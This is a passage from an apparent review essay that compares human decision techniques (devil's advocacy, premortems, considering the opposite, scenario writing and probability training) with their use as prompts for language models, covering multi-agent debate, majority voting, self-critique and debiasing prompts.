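Most of these studies measure "quality" by rating a written plan, because a strategy case has no answer key. A hidden profile task does have a best option, which the group can identify only by pooling the different facts given to each member. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on such a task than groups that discussed it freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments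 suggest that the benefit shrinks when the crucial facts are harder to piece together.

### Number and balance of ideas

The best-known evidence against devil's advocacy comes from Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, who describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four were separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000.

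Each participant then read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from the other three people. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. In some groups the participants believed that B really held this view, and in others they believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

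Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter wrote more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that using a devil's advocate leads people to convince themselves they were right all along.

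That conclusion goes a little further than the result. The reported difference is between the devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter, but showing that an advocate entrenches people's views would require the advocate to do worse than no dissent at all. The case also had no correct award, so the experiment measured how people thought but not how well they decided.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the solutions participants proposed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. The researchers compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one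 known to believe it.

Authentic dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three. It made no difference what the devil's advocate believed. This is surprising because the advocate who was known to believe the assigned position gave the group the same arguments as the authentic dissenter and sincerely held the same opinion. The only difference was the experimenter's request. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a role, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

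Assigned advocates in real groups may do worse than Nemeth's, who had a good script. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for what they do not believe, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for constantly objecting. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, adds that many assigned advocates do not press hard because they have little to gain by it.

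### Information search and confidence

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his collaborators describe an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option at the start, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group sought information that supported its favourite option.

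Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect, because groups that are sure of their choice have less reason to look for evidence against it.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested decision quality directly in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the right candidate significantly more often, even if every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still if someone favoured the right candidate from the start. Groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively, which explained most of the benefit.

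Dissenters can therefore help a group without being right, as Nemeth argues. But in this experiment, the facts the group needed were already spread across three people, and disagreement led them to share those facts.

The two kinds of dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups' tendency to put more money into a losing option. This tendency was weaker when group members already disagreed and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made members with real doubts feel free to voice them.

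### Why the verdicts differ

Reviewers of intelligence analysis techniques have mostly favored devil's advocacy. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, concludes that conflict tends to improve analysis, and a 2023 review found empirical support for devil's advocacy but none for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Nemeth, however, advises people to stop using devil's advocacy.

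Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare devil's advocacy with different alternatives. The favourable experiments compared it with consensus, free discussion or unchallenged advice, and scored the resulting decision. Nemeth compared it with an authentic dissenter and scored thoughts and solutions. An assigned critic can easily be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. A team whose members all agree may not have a sincere critic, so Nemeth's comparison does not settle what that team should do.

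The settings differ too. A live advocate on a hidden profile task can question people until they mention a fact they had left out, whereas Nemeth's scripted dissenters could not respond to anything the participants wrote.

### What this predicts for a model

A model told to argue against its own draft will nearly always produce an argument. That makes the mere existence of the argument worthless as evidence. Suppose 70 percent of a model's drafts are right. If the critic objects to every draft, then a draft that has just received an objection is still 70 percent likely to be right. Now suppose a critic is free to say nothing, and objects to 60 percent of wrong drafts and 10 percent of right ones. After an objection from this critic, the probability that the draft is right is

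(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28 percent.

An objection made on instruction can help only if it contains something the first answer lacked, such as an overlooked fact, a calculation error, or an explanation that fits the figures better. "Fewer customers may have written in" might do this if the manager's message included the monthly counts and the draft ignored them. "The figures may be unreliable" is too general to help, because it applies to any draft.

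The human results suggest that this condition will be harder for a model to meet than for a group. Much of the benefit in the hidden profile experiments came from facts that only one person had. A model reviewing its own draft has no colleague with different information, so it can only find facts that it already had but failed to use.

Authentic dissent has a rough counterpart in a single model. When a model answers the same question ten times, four of its answers might differ from the majority without anyone having told it to disagree. This disagreement helps indicate how far to trust the majority answer, although all ten runs may share the same mistake. If the parallel holds, a vote among independent answers should do about as well as a staged argument that uses the same amount of compute.

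### Prompts that tell one model to object

Models object when told to. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), which develops a method for training models on their own debates, notes that phrases such as "identify any errors" reliably trigger words like "mistake" and "step X is wrong", which models learned during earlier training. To address this, it proposes a stricter prompt. Each model first explains why its own answer might be wrong, then criticises exactly two other models' answers, naming a specific flaw or a step it cannot verify. It may change its own answer only if it supplies at least one new reasoning step, though that step can also be wrong.

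*When Roles Fail* (2026) shows that models keep to some assigned positions more reliably than others. In a system for analysing political statements, one model had to read each statement charitably and another critically. A single fact that contradicted the statement was enough to make the charitable model give up its role, and Claude Sonnet sometimes switched to the opposite side. Supporting facts affected the critic less, and it kept to its role 78 percent of the time even under unfavourable conditions.

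A human advocate who does not believe the objections tends to go easy on the group. A model critic seems more likely to do the opposite and keep attacking a claim that the facts support. If the model then revises its draft to satisfy the critic, it will turn right answers into wrong ones.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, use a single-model devil's advocate in a more cautious way. Their prompt has a model do the following in one response:

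1. Answer the question and justify the answer step by step.
2. Argue for a plausible alternative, whether or not it seems right.
3. Choose a final answer and state its confidence in each side.

A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and contrasts, along with the stated confidence, to predict whether a full debate between several models is worth running. If both sides look equally strong, a debate may help. If one side looks much stronger, the answer is probably either already right or wrong in a way that debate will not fix.

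The self-critique mostly detects hesitation, and a separate debate corrects the answers. Fan and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 13.5 percent and token savings of up to 92 percent compared with five other methods. Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and users generally pay by the token. These gains come from the whole system of prompt, classifier and debate, so they are not evidence that arguing with itself makes a model more accurate. Fan and colleagues built the classifier because wrong answers often came with high stated confidence, which made confidence a poor guide by itself.

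*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Ilaria Schlitz's interview with Nemeth, describes a more demanding version of the exercise. After deciding on a purchase, staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about the memo. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group without a dissenter can get. Nobody has measured its effect on the firm's returns, but several days of work can turn up facts that the original decision missed. A model can't find new facts this way if it writes its counterargument in the same response as its answer, without looking anything up.

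### Debates with an assigned opponent

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers. Some versions assign each debater a side. Before building their own system, Fan and colleagues tested a version in which one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a third moderates. They compared it with a single step-by-step answer on six sets of questions, three of them about pictures.

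They also counted how often the debate changed a wrong answer to a right one and the reverse, and the fix and break rates follow from those counts:

| Questions | Right before debate | Right after debate | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 76.4% | 67% | 20% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 51% | 9% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 86.8% | 89.5% | 52% | 5% |
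| Pictures (VQA-v2) | 77.5% | 81.0% | 41% | 7% |
| Pictures and outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 42% | 4% |
| Science with pictures (ScienceQA) | 86.0% | 89.4% | 56% | 5% |

Debate helped on all six. On school maths it corrected two thirds of the wrong answers but made a fifth of the right ones wrong. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any model that was already right more than about 77 percent of the time, and today's leading models are far above that on school maths. A stronger model would probably change a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, as in the rows with higher starting accuracy, so the 77 percent figure is only an illustration.

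Knowing when to debate would also help. If someone could hold a debate only on the maths questions where it turns a wrong answer right, accuracy would rise to 90.4 percent instead of 76.4.

But the debates used roughly four to six times as many tokens as the single answers. With that many tokens, one could instead sample several answers from the model and take the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Debate has to beat a vote that uses the same number of tokens before the improvement can be credited to the argument itself.

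### Debate against voting at equal cost

*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the two parts of debate, getting several answers and letting the models exchange arguments. Majority voting alone raised one model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1 to 76.9 percent, and another's from 62.0 to 72.4 percent. Voting accounted for most of the improvement that people had credited to debate.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a larger test, covering 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine responses. Debate scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a single answer on school maths, 6.6 higher on MMLU and 5.7 higher on a test of common sense, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

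The debates repaired errors, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones on every task, but nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent before any exchange to 87.2 percent after one, then stayed flat through three more, and on the common sense questions it declined. On this evidence, a devil's advocate prompt that runs for five rounds would gain little after the first.

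*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate between copies of one model with self-correction, in which each copy reviews its own work alone. On a hard version of the school maths test, Llama-3.1-8B got 39.3 percent right after debate and 41.0 percent after self-correction, a difference that could be due to chance. On hard MMLU questions, self-correction matched or beat debate for all three models tested. A control that replaced debate with noise also substantially beat a single answer, which suggests that some of the gain from any multi-round method comes from answering the question again.

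Other results favour debate, usually by a little. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage over voting at equal cost, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a comparison with equal compute in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. It also describes a comparison in which a single model call matched or beat five multi-agent designs with the same budget of reasoning tokens. The multi-agent designs caught up only when the text the models were working from was heavily corrupted.

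The clearest win for debate is in *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that online listings imply but don't state. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate between two agents over five rounds was right 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for voting and 85.7 percent for a single answer. Debates with three to five agents and two rounds scored between 85.2 and 86.8 percent, at best about the same as voting. Picking the best of several debate formats after seeing the results tends to overstate the benefit of debate, so the 1.2-point lead over voting needs to be tested again on new data.

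The results differ for safety. *RedDebate* (2025) has models debate how to respond to harmful requests, in one version with a critic told to reject answers whatever their merit. Three turns of debate produced fewer unsafe responses than self-critique did, even when self-critique had as many output tokens. A critic that always objects may suit this task because an unnecessary objection does little harm when responses are scored only on whether they are unsafe, whereas on a maths question it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

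Debate looks more promising when the participants differ. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bath, also finds that debate makes answers more accurate when the models are sufficiently different, even if some of them perform poorly alone. Pecher draws on a theory that people reason best by arguing with one another. On a classic logic puzzle, about 10 percent of people succeed alone, compared with 70 to 80 percent of small groups, provided at least one member has the right insight.

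A second model can supply that insight if it learned something the first did not, but two copies of the same model with the same prompt have the same knowledge. The money spent on adding a different model might be better spent on one stronger model. In one comparison in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking*, a model with 8 billion parameters did worse in every configuration, with or without debate, than a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

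## Imagining failure and opposite outcomes in human forecasting

In devil's advocacy, a second person raises the objections. A forecaster working alone has to come up with them, as does a model reviewing its own draft. Psychologists have tested three ways of doing this. In considering the opposite, a forecaster lists reasons why the favoured answer might be wrong. In a premortem, a planner assumes that the plan has failed and then explains why. In scenario writing, a forecaster writes short stories about different ways the future might go.

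There is good evidence that these exercises change people's confidence, but much less that they make forecasts more accurate, partly because many of the experiments didn't measure accuracy.

### Considering the opposite

People are usually more confident in their answers than their record justifies. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for reasons that support the answer they have chosen and neglect other reasons. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each answer.

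The results for the 68 people who completed the task properly were:

| | Ordinary instructions | Listing reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Under ordinary instructions, the volunteers scored barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Listing reasons improved the score, and just under half of the improvement came from better calibration. The increase in correct answers may be due to chance.

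A second experiment tested which reasons matter by having 200 volunteers choose an answer and then write one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway. Writing one of each had no statistically significant effect. Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort helps little unless it goes into finding reasons that contradict the chosen answer.

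The contrast between "one against" and "one of each" is weaker than it sounds. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, from 0.015 to 0.009 in the group that wrote only a reason against and from 0.012 to 0.006 in the group that wrote a reason for and a reason against, but only one of these improvements was statistically significant.

Some volunteers also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Among those who did list objections in the first experiment, confidence in an answer correlated with the strength of their first reason for it (0.66) but not with the strength of their first reason against it (−0.02). Listing objections seems to have made people less sure in general, but no less sure of answers with strong objections than of answers with weak ones.

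Other experiments apply the technique to different biases. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, had students with firm views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this position tend to find fault with the study they dislike and end up with stronger views. Telling the students to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this, but it helped to have them ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

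Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled toward a number they have seen. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less influenced by such a number when they listed arguments against it. In Fischhoff's experiments, a similar exercise greatly reduced hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was predictable all along. Participants wrote a short explanation of how the opposite outcome could have happened. Warnings and appeals to try harder did not reduce the bias.

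These are all measures of bias. Less bias should usually mean better judgment, but the technique has also failed to improve real forecasts. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers stated a goal for a case and how likely they were to achieve it. Some first listed reasons why they might fall short, and they were no better calibrated than the others. A lawyer preparing a case has probably spent months thinking about how it could go wrong, so the exercise may have added nothing new.

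Overconfidence may also come from neglecting missing information. *Known Unknowns* (2015) attributes much of it to this neglect, as opposed to biased use of the information people have. Asking people to list what they did not know reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative. It also lowered confidence mainly on subjects where they had been overconfident, which is more useful than lowering it in general. In the customer support example, this favours the question about which missing fact would most change the answer.

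### Asking for too many counterarguments

The psychologists Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for many reasons against an answer can backfire. Their participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and learned how it ended. Some then listed two ways it could have ended differently, and others listed ten. The group asked for ten thought the actual outcome had been more predictable than the group asked for two did.

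People can easily think of two alternative outcomes but struggle to think of ten, and they seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. *Decision-Making*, a psychology textbook chapter, describes the same effect in how people see themselves. People who had to recall 6 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as more assertive than those who had to recall 12. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a research review, gives a related explanation for why the past looks inevitable: people mistake how easily they can understand an outcome for how likely it was.

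This is compatible with the 1980 experiment, in which people listed every reason they could find and became better calibrated, because those volunteers had no quota. They wrote roughly three reasons per question and stopped when they ran out, so they had less cause to notice how hard it would have been to find an eleventh or twelfth.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem as a remedy for overconfidence in plans and for team members' reluctance to voice doubts about a project their colleagues like. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique. Team members each write down possible reasons for the failure on their own and read them out one at a time, and the leader then strengthens the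 plan.

Klein's evidence for the change of wording is a 1989 study, which Klein misreads as showing a 30 percent gain in people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study who imagined an event as certain produced about 30 percent more reasons. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins ran the best-known controlled test of the premortem in 2010. They had 178 students each use one of five methods to evaluate a plan for a university lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

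Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. If the plan was sound, the premortem made the students' judgment worse. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) has the same limitation. In its first experiment, 53 students answered questions about a plan for responding to a security breach, and those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment with 43 students found no clear difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, which is mildly encouraging for self-review, since it is done alone.

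Two studies measured more than confidence. In one, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers look for risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel that did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found more good risks than brainstorming teams, and they more often found the serious problems that had come up unexpectedly in the real project on which the exercise was based. This is the best evidence that premortems find real errors, but the sample was only about 20 teams of four to six people.

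*Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis by Peabody, describes a field test in which 52 army cadets worked in teams on six short exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the army's standard way of reviewing a plan. But in a laboratory comparison, the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking people to imagine the worst case. Perhaps any instruction that makes people look for serious problems would provide most of the benefit.

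The largest study, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), is less favourable. It tested 2,345 people who were predicting basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, and led them to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results, such as by researching the question or updating a prediction.

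Engineers who look for flaws in a design can fix the ones they find, but someone who imagines a basketball prediction failing because a star player was injured has a reason to be less confident without having a better prediction. *Planning 101*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly says that imagining failure helps people find and fix problems, while looking at comparable past cases helps them correct an estimate.

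### Scenarios and the unpacking effect

Scenario writers try to avoid fixing on one expected future by writing out several, including some that seem unlikely, and describing how each could come about. This is risky because a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, even if every step sounds reasonable.

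Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on some twenty years of their forecasts. Experts estimated the probabilities of various futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then worked through scenarios leading to those futures and estimated the probabilities again. The exercise led many of them to assign too much probability to too many outcomes, and the total for mutually exclusive futures rose well above 100 percent. This also tended to make the forecasts less accurate, since dramatic changes mostly did not happen.

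The exercise did most harm to the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who were otherwise better forecasters than those he called "hedgehogs". LeCompte's review of his book, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes foxes as open-minded and self-critical and hedgehogs as rigid and doctrinaire. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that did not fit their views, whereas foxes took them seriously.

The foxes' openness was an advantage when they responded to real events. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. But a person who readily changes their mind may also respond to made-up scenarios, which, unlike real events, are not evidence.

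The inflated totals are an example of the unpacking effect. When people break an outcome into parts and judge each part separately, the parts often add up to more than the probability they gave the whole. In the customer support example, suppose an analyst gives a 30 percent probability that something other than the new software was the main reason reply times fell. A colleague then asks about each possible reason in turn:

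| Main reason reply times fell | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer customers wrote in | 20% |
| The team hired more people | 15% |
| Customers asked easier questions | 15% |
| Something else | 10% |
| Total | 60% |

Only one of these can be the *main* reason, so their total probability should still be 30 percent, but it has doubled to 60. If the analyst subtracts that from 100, the probability that the software was the main reason falls from 70 percent to 40, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the software, the customers or the team.

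David Mandel, who helped run the four-tribes experiment, measured the effect in two experiments on forecasts of terrorism. Students judged the probability of an attack, either as a whole or split into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by people unaffiliated with it. On average, the probabilities of the two parts added up to 2.4 times the probability of the whole. The intelligence analysts in the four-tribes experiment made the same kind of error.

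Unpacking an outcome can improve a forecaster's judgment if they had forgotten some of the possibilities and estimated the whole too low. But they can't tell from the inflated total whether this has happened. They should at least check that the parts add up to the whole and, if they don't, decide which figure to change.

### An hour of training in probability

The Good Judgment Project instead tested whether training improves forecasts. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran it between 2011 and 2015 as an entry in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known.

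The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases whose outcomes provide a base rate. If a forecaster is judging whether a leader will fall within six months, the comparison class might be all leaders in similar political trouble. The training also covered historical trends, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases such as overconfidence. Later versions added advice on political questions, including seeking out other perspectives and allowing for unexpected events.

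In the first year, some volunteers instead received scenario training, which taught them to explore assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already learned to do. Unlike a bare scenario exercise, it also taught them to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The project combined the two courses from the second year.

| Year | Training | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
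|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Combined | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Combined | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores add the squared errors for both outcomes, so always saying 50 percent on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The improvements were modest, but they appeared in all four years, on real events, and trained forecasters were still more accurate at the end of each roughly nine-month season. They could reread the material during the season, and returning volunteers took the training again each year, so the results do not show how long the benefit of a single session would last.

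It is unclear whether scenario training was as good as probability training. The table includes only people who answered more than 30 questions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed a larger first-year sample of about 1,600 people and found that probability training did better than scenario training, which did better than none. Among people forecasting alone, in the middle weeks of a question, those with scenario training or no training scored 0.40, and those with probability training scored 0.36.

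Mellers and colleagues also found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can improve calibration by becoming less confident about everything, but better resolution requires different changes to different forecasts. In the 1980 experiment on listing reasons, only the improvement in calibration was statistically significant.

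In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used when they explained a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes were the most accurate, and this was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. Reviewing past forecasts was linked to worse scores, probably because people do this after they have been wrong. Taking other perspectives into account, the principle on the list closest to considering the opposite, was also linked to worse scores. Allowing for wild cards made no clear difference.

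This suggests that using base rates helped, but it does not show how much of the gain came from them. Forecasters chose which principles to use, and they may have used comparison classes on the questions where good ones were easy to find. They cited comparison classes in only 580 of about 6,700 explanations. The list of principles also had no separate item for criticising one's own forecast, and the project never randomly assigned people to learn one principle without the others.

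Trained forecasters also returned to questions more often, making more forecasts per question than untrained ones in every year (4.3 against 1.9 in the third). In two of the four years, this statistically explained a small part of their advantage. Someone who returns to a question a month later has new information, which a model in intrinsic self-correction lacks.

### From forecasters to prompts

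A prompt that asks a model to imagine failure, tell stories about other outcomes or list many objections should change its confidence more than its accuracy. An objection is a reason to lower a probability, but it rarely shows by how much. Suppose a draft gives a 90 percent probability that new software cut reply times. A premortem might raise the possibility that fewer customers wrote in or that the figures left out a busy week. Either would be a reason to go below 90 percent, without showing whether the right figure is 80 or 30.

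A base rate helps to settle that. Say that one purchase in four of this kind produces a gain of this size. Say also that a fall in reply times like the one the manager saw has an 80 percent chance of occurring if the software works and a 20 percent chance if it does not. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) ≈ 57 percent.

The figures are invented, but the manager could check or dispute each one. Prompting the model to name a comparison class, estimate its base rate and then adjust for the details of the case should therefore work better than prompting it only for objections. This should help most where the draft has ignored the base rate, but it will do harm if the model picks an unsuitable comparison class or makes up the rate.

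Quotas for alternatives may affect models differently from people. Sanna and Schwarz's participants struggled to think of ten alternatives and took this as a sign that the alternatives were weak. A model can list ten easily, so a quota of ten seems more likely to lower its confidence too far than to raise it. Scenario prompts carry a similar risk, because each scenario gives the model another outcome to assign probability to. They should be safer if the prompt also requires all the outcomes' probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

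## Intelligence and forecasting techniques used as prompts

The predictions about prompts in the last three sections come from experiments on people. Whether they hold for a language model depends on what caused each result.

### What should carry over from people to models

Findings about a procedure itself, or about the information available to a reviewer, should transfer to AI models because they don't depend on how models think. The scoring rule in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) discards supporting evidence and ignores base rates, so it will sometimes rank the wrong hypothesis first, whether an analyst, a model or a spreadsheet applies it. A reviewer who learns nothing new can only make better use of existing information, which limits a model as much as a forecaster working alone.

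Findings about human motives and feelings are less likely to apply to AI models. The premortem is partly a remedy for people's reluctance to criticise a plan their colleagues like, and devil's advocates soften their criticism when the group might resent them. A model reviewing its own draft has no colleagues to offend and no reputation tied to its first answer, and it does not tire as it reviews more evidence.

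Models have biases, some of which resemble people's, but the causes may differ. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) treats one such bias, loss aversion in gambling decisions, as imitation of human behaviour. A technique that helps people by making them slow down may therefore not help a model, or may help it for a different reason.

Unlike a person, a model can also start again with no memory of its draft. People who consider the opposite are trying to reduce the influence of an answer they have already given. In the customer support example, the manager could open a new session and ask again whether the software cut reply times. The first draft cannot influence the second answer, although both will probably share any mistake that comes from missing knowledge.

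### Human remedies for bias, tried on models

Techniques for reducing human bias have had mixed results in experiments with AI models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models on the kind of questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to show that people judge gains, losses and probabilities inconsistently. Telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced the biases modestly, but giving it a four-step procedure for deciding rationally did not. Giving models the key findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper reduced rational responses by about 29 percent and increased humanlike ones by about 20 percent.

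This last result has no obvious counterpart in the human experiments, where warning people about hindsight bias did little to reduce it but did not make them more biased. A model trained on human writing may reproduce a bias when a prompt describes it, which is a reason for caution about prompts that explain human errors at length.

The effect also varies from bias to bias. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised three models' accuracy on questions about the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events) from 16.5 to 24.2 percent. They lowered accuracy on questions about hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing rewards that come soon) from 42.8 to 21.8 percent. The proposed explanation for the drop is that the instructions interfered with rules of thumb that were giving correct answers.

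Changing the task sometimes works better than adding advice. When ChatGPT had to accept or reject six gambles together instead of one after another, it showed the loss aversion reported in *Mimicry without understanding* only where gains and losses were equal, so that arithmetic favoured neither choice. Naming a specific error can also help. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), judge models critique their own verdicts for one named bias and then judge again. This raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on tests of bias towards longer answers from 76.4 to 91.6 percent, and the method rarely did harm across models. But whoever wrote the prompt already knew which error to look for, while someone who asks a model to review an ordinary draft usually doesn't.

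The most encouraging result comes from a puzzle about confirmation bias. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tested only triples that fitted it. The actual rule was any increasing sequence, so all of those triples fitted it too, and people learned little from testing them.

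In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles of this kind, with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They also tried two remedies that help people. In "think in opposites", the model picks a property of its last triple and proposes a triple that reverses it. In "dual goal", it looks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The table gives the average share of puzzles solved, calculated from the published results for each model. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer.

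| | Five standard models | Six reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 19% | 42% |
| Think in opposites | 25% | 55% |
| Dual goal | 13% | 57% |

*Failing to Falsify* reports a rise from 42 to 56 percent in puzzles solved, but that figure matches only the reasoning models. For the standard models, one remedy helped slightly and the other hurt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already solved 73 percent of the puzzles, improved only to 78 percent. Some of the gain may come from writing more, since the smallest reasoning model wrote about 1,700 to 2,100 tokens per turn with the remedies and 1,100 without. Longer output can't explain all of the gain, because QwQ-32B wrote less when thinking in opposites and still solved more puzzles.

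This agrees with Koriat and colleagues' finding that people gain from looking for reasons against their answer. However, the models in the puzzle received a truthful yes or no after every test, and the remedies helped them choose more informative tests. A model reviewing its own draft has no tests to run, so if it is told to look for contrary evidence, it can find only evidence it already has.

### Thirty-eight forecasting prompts

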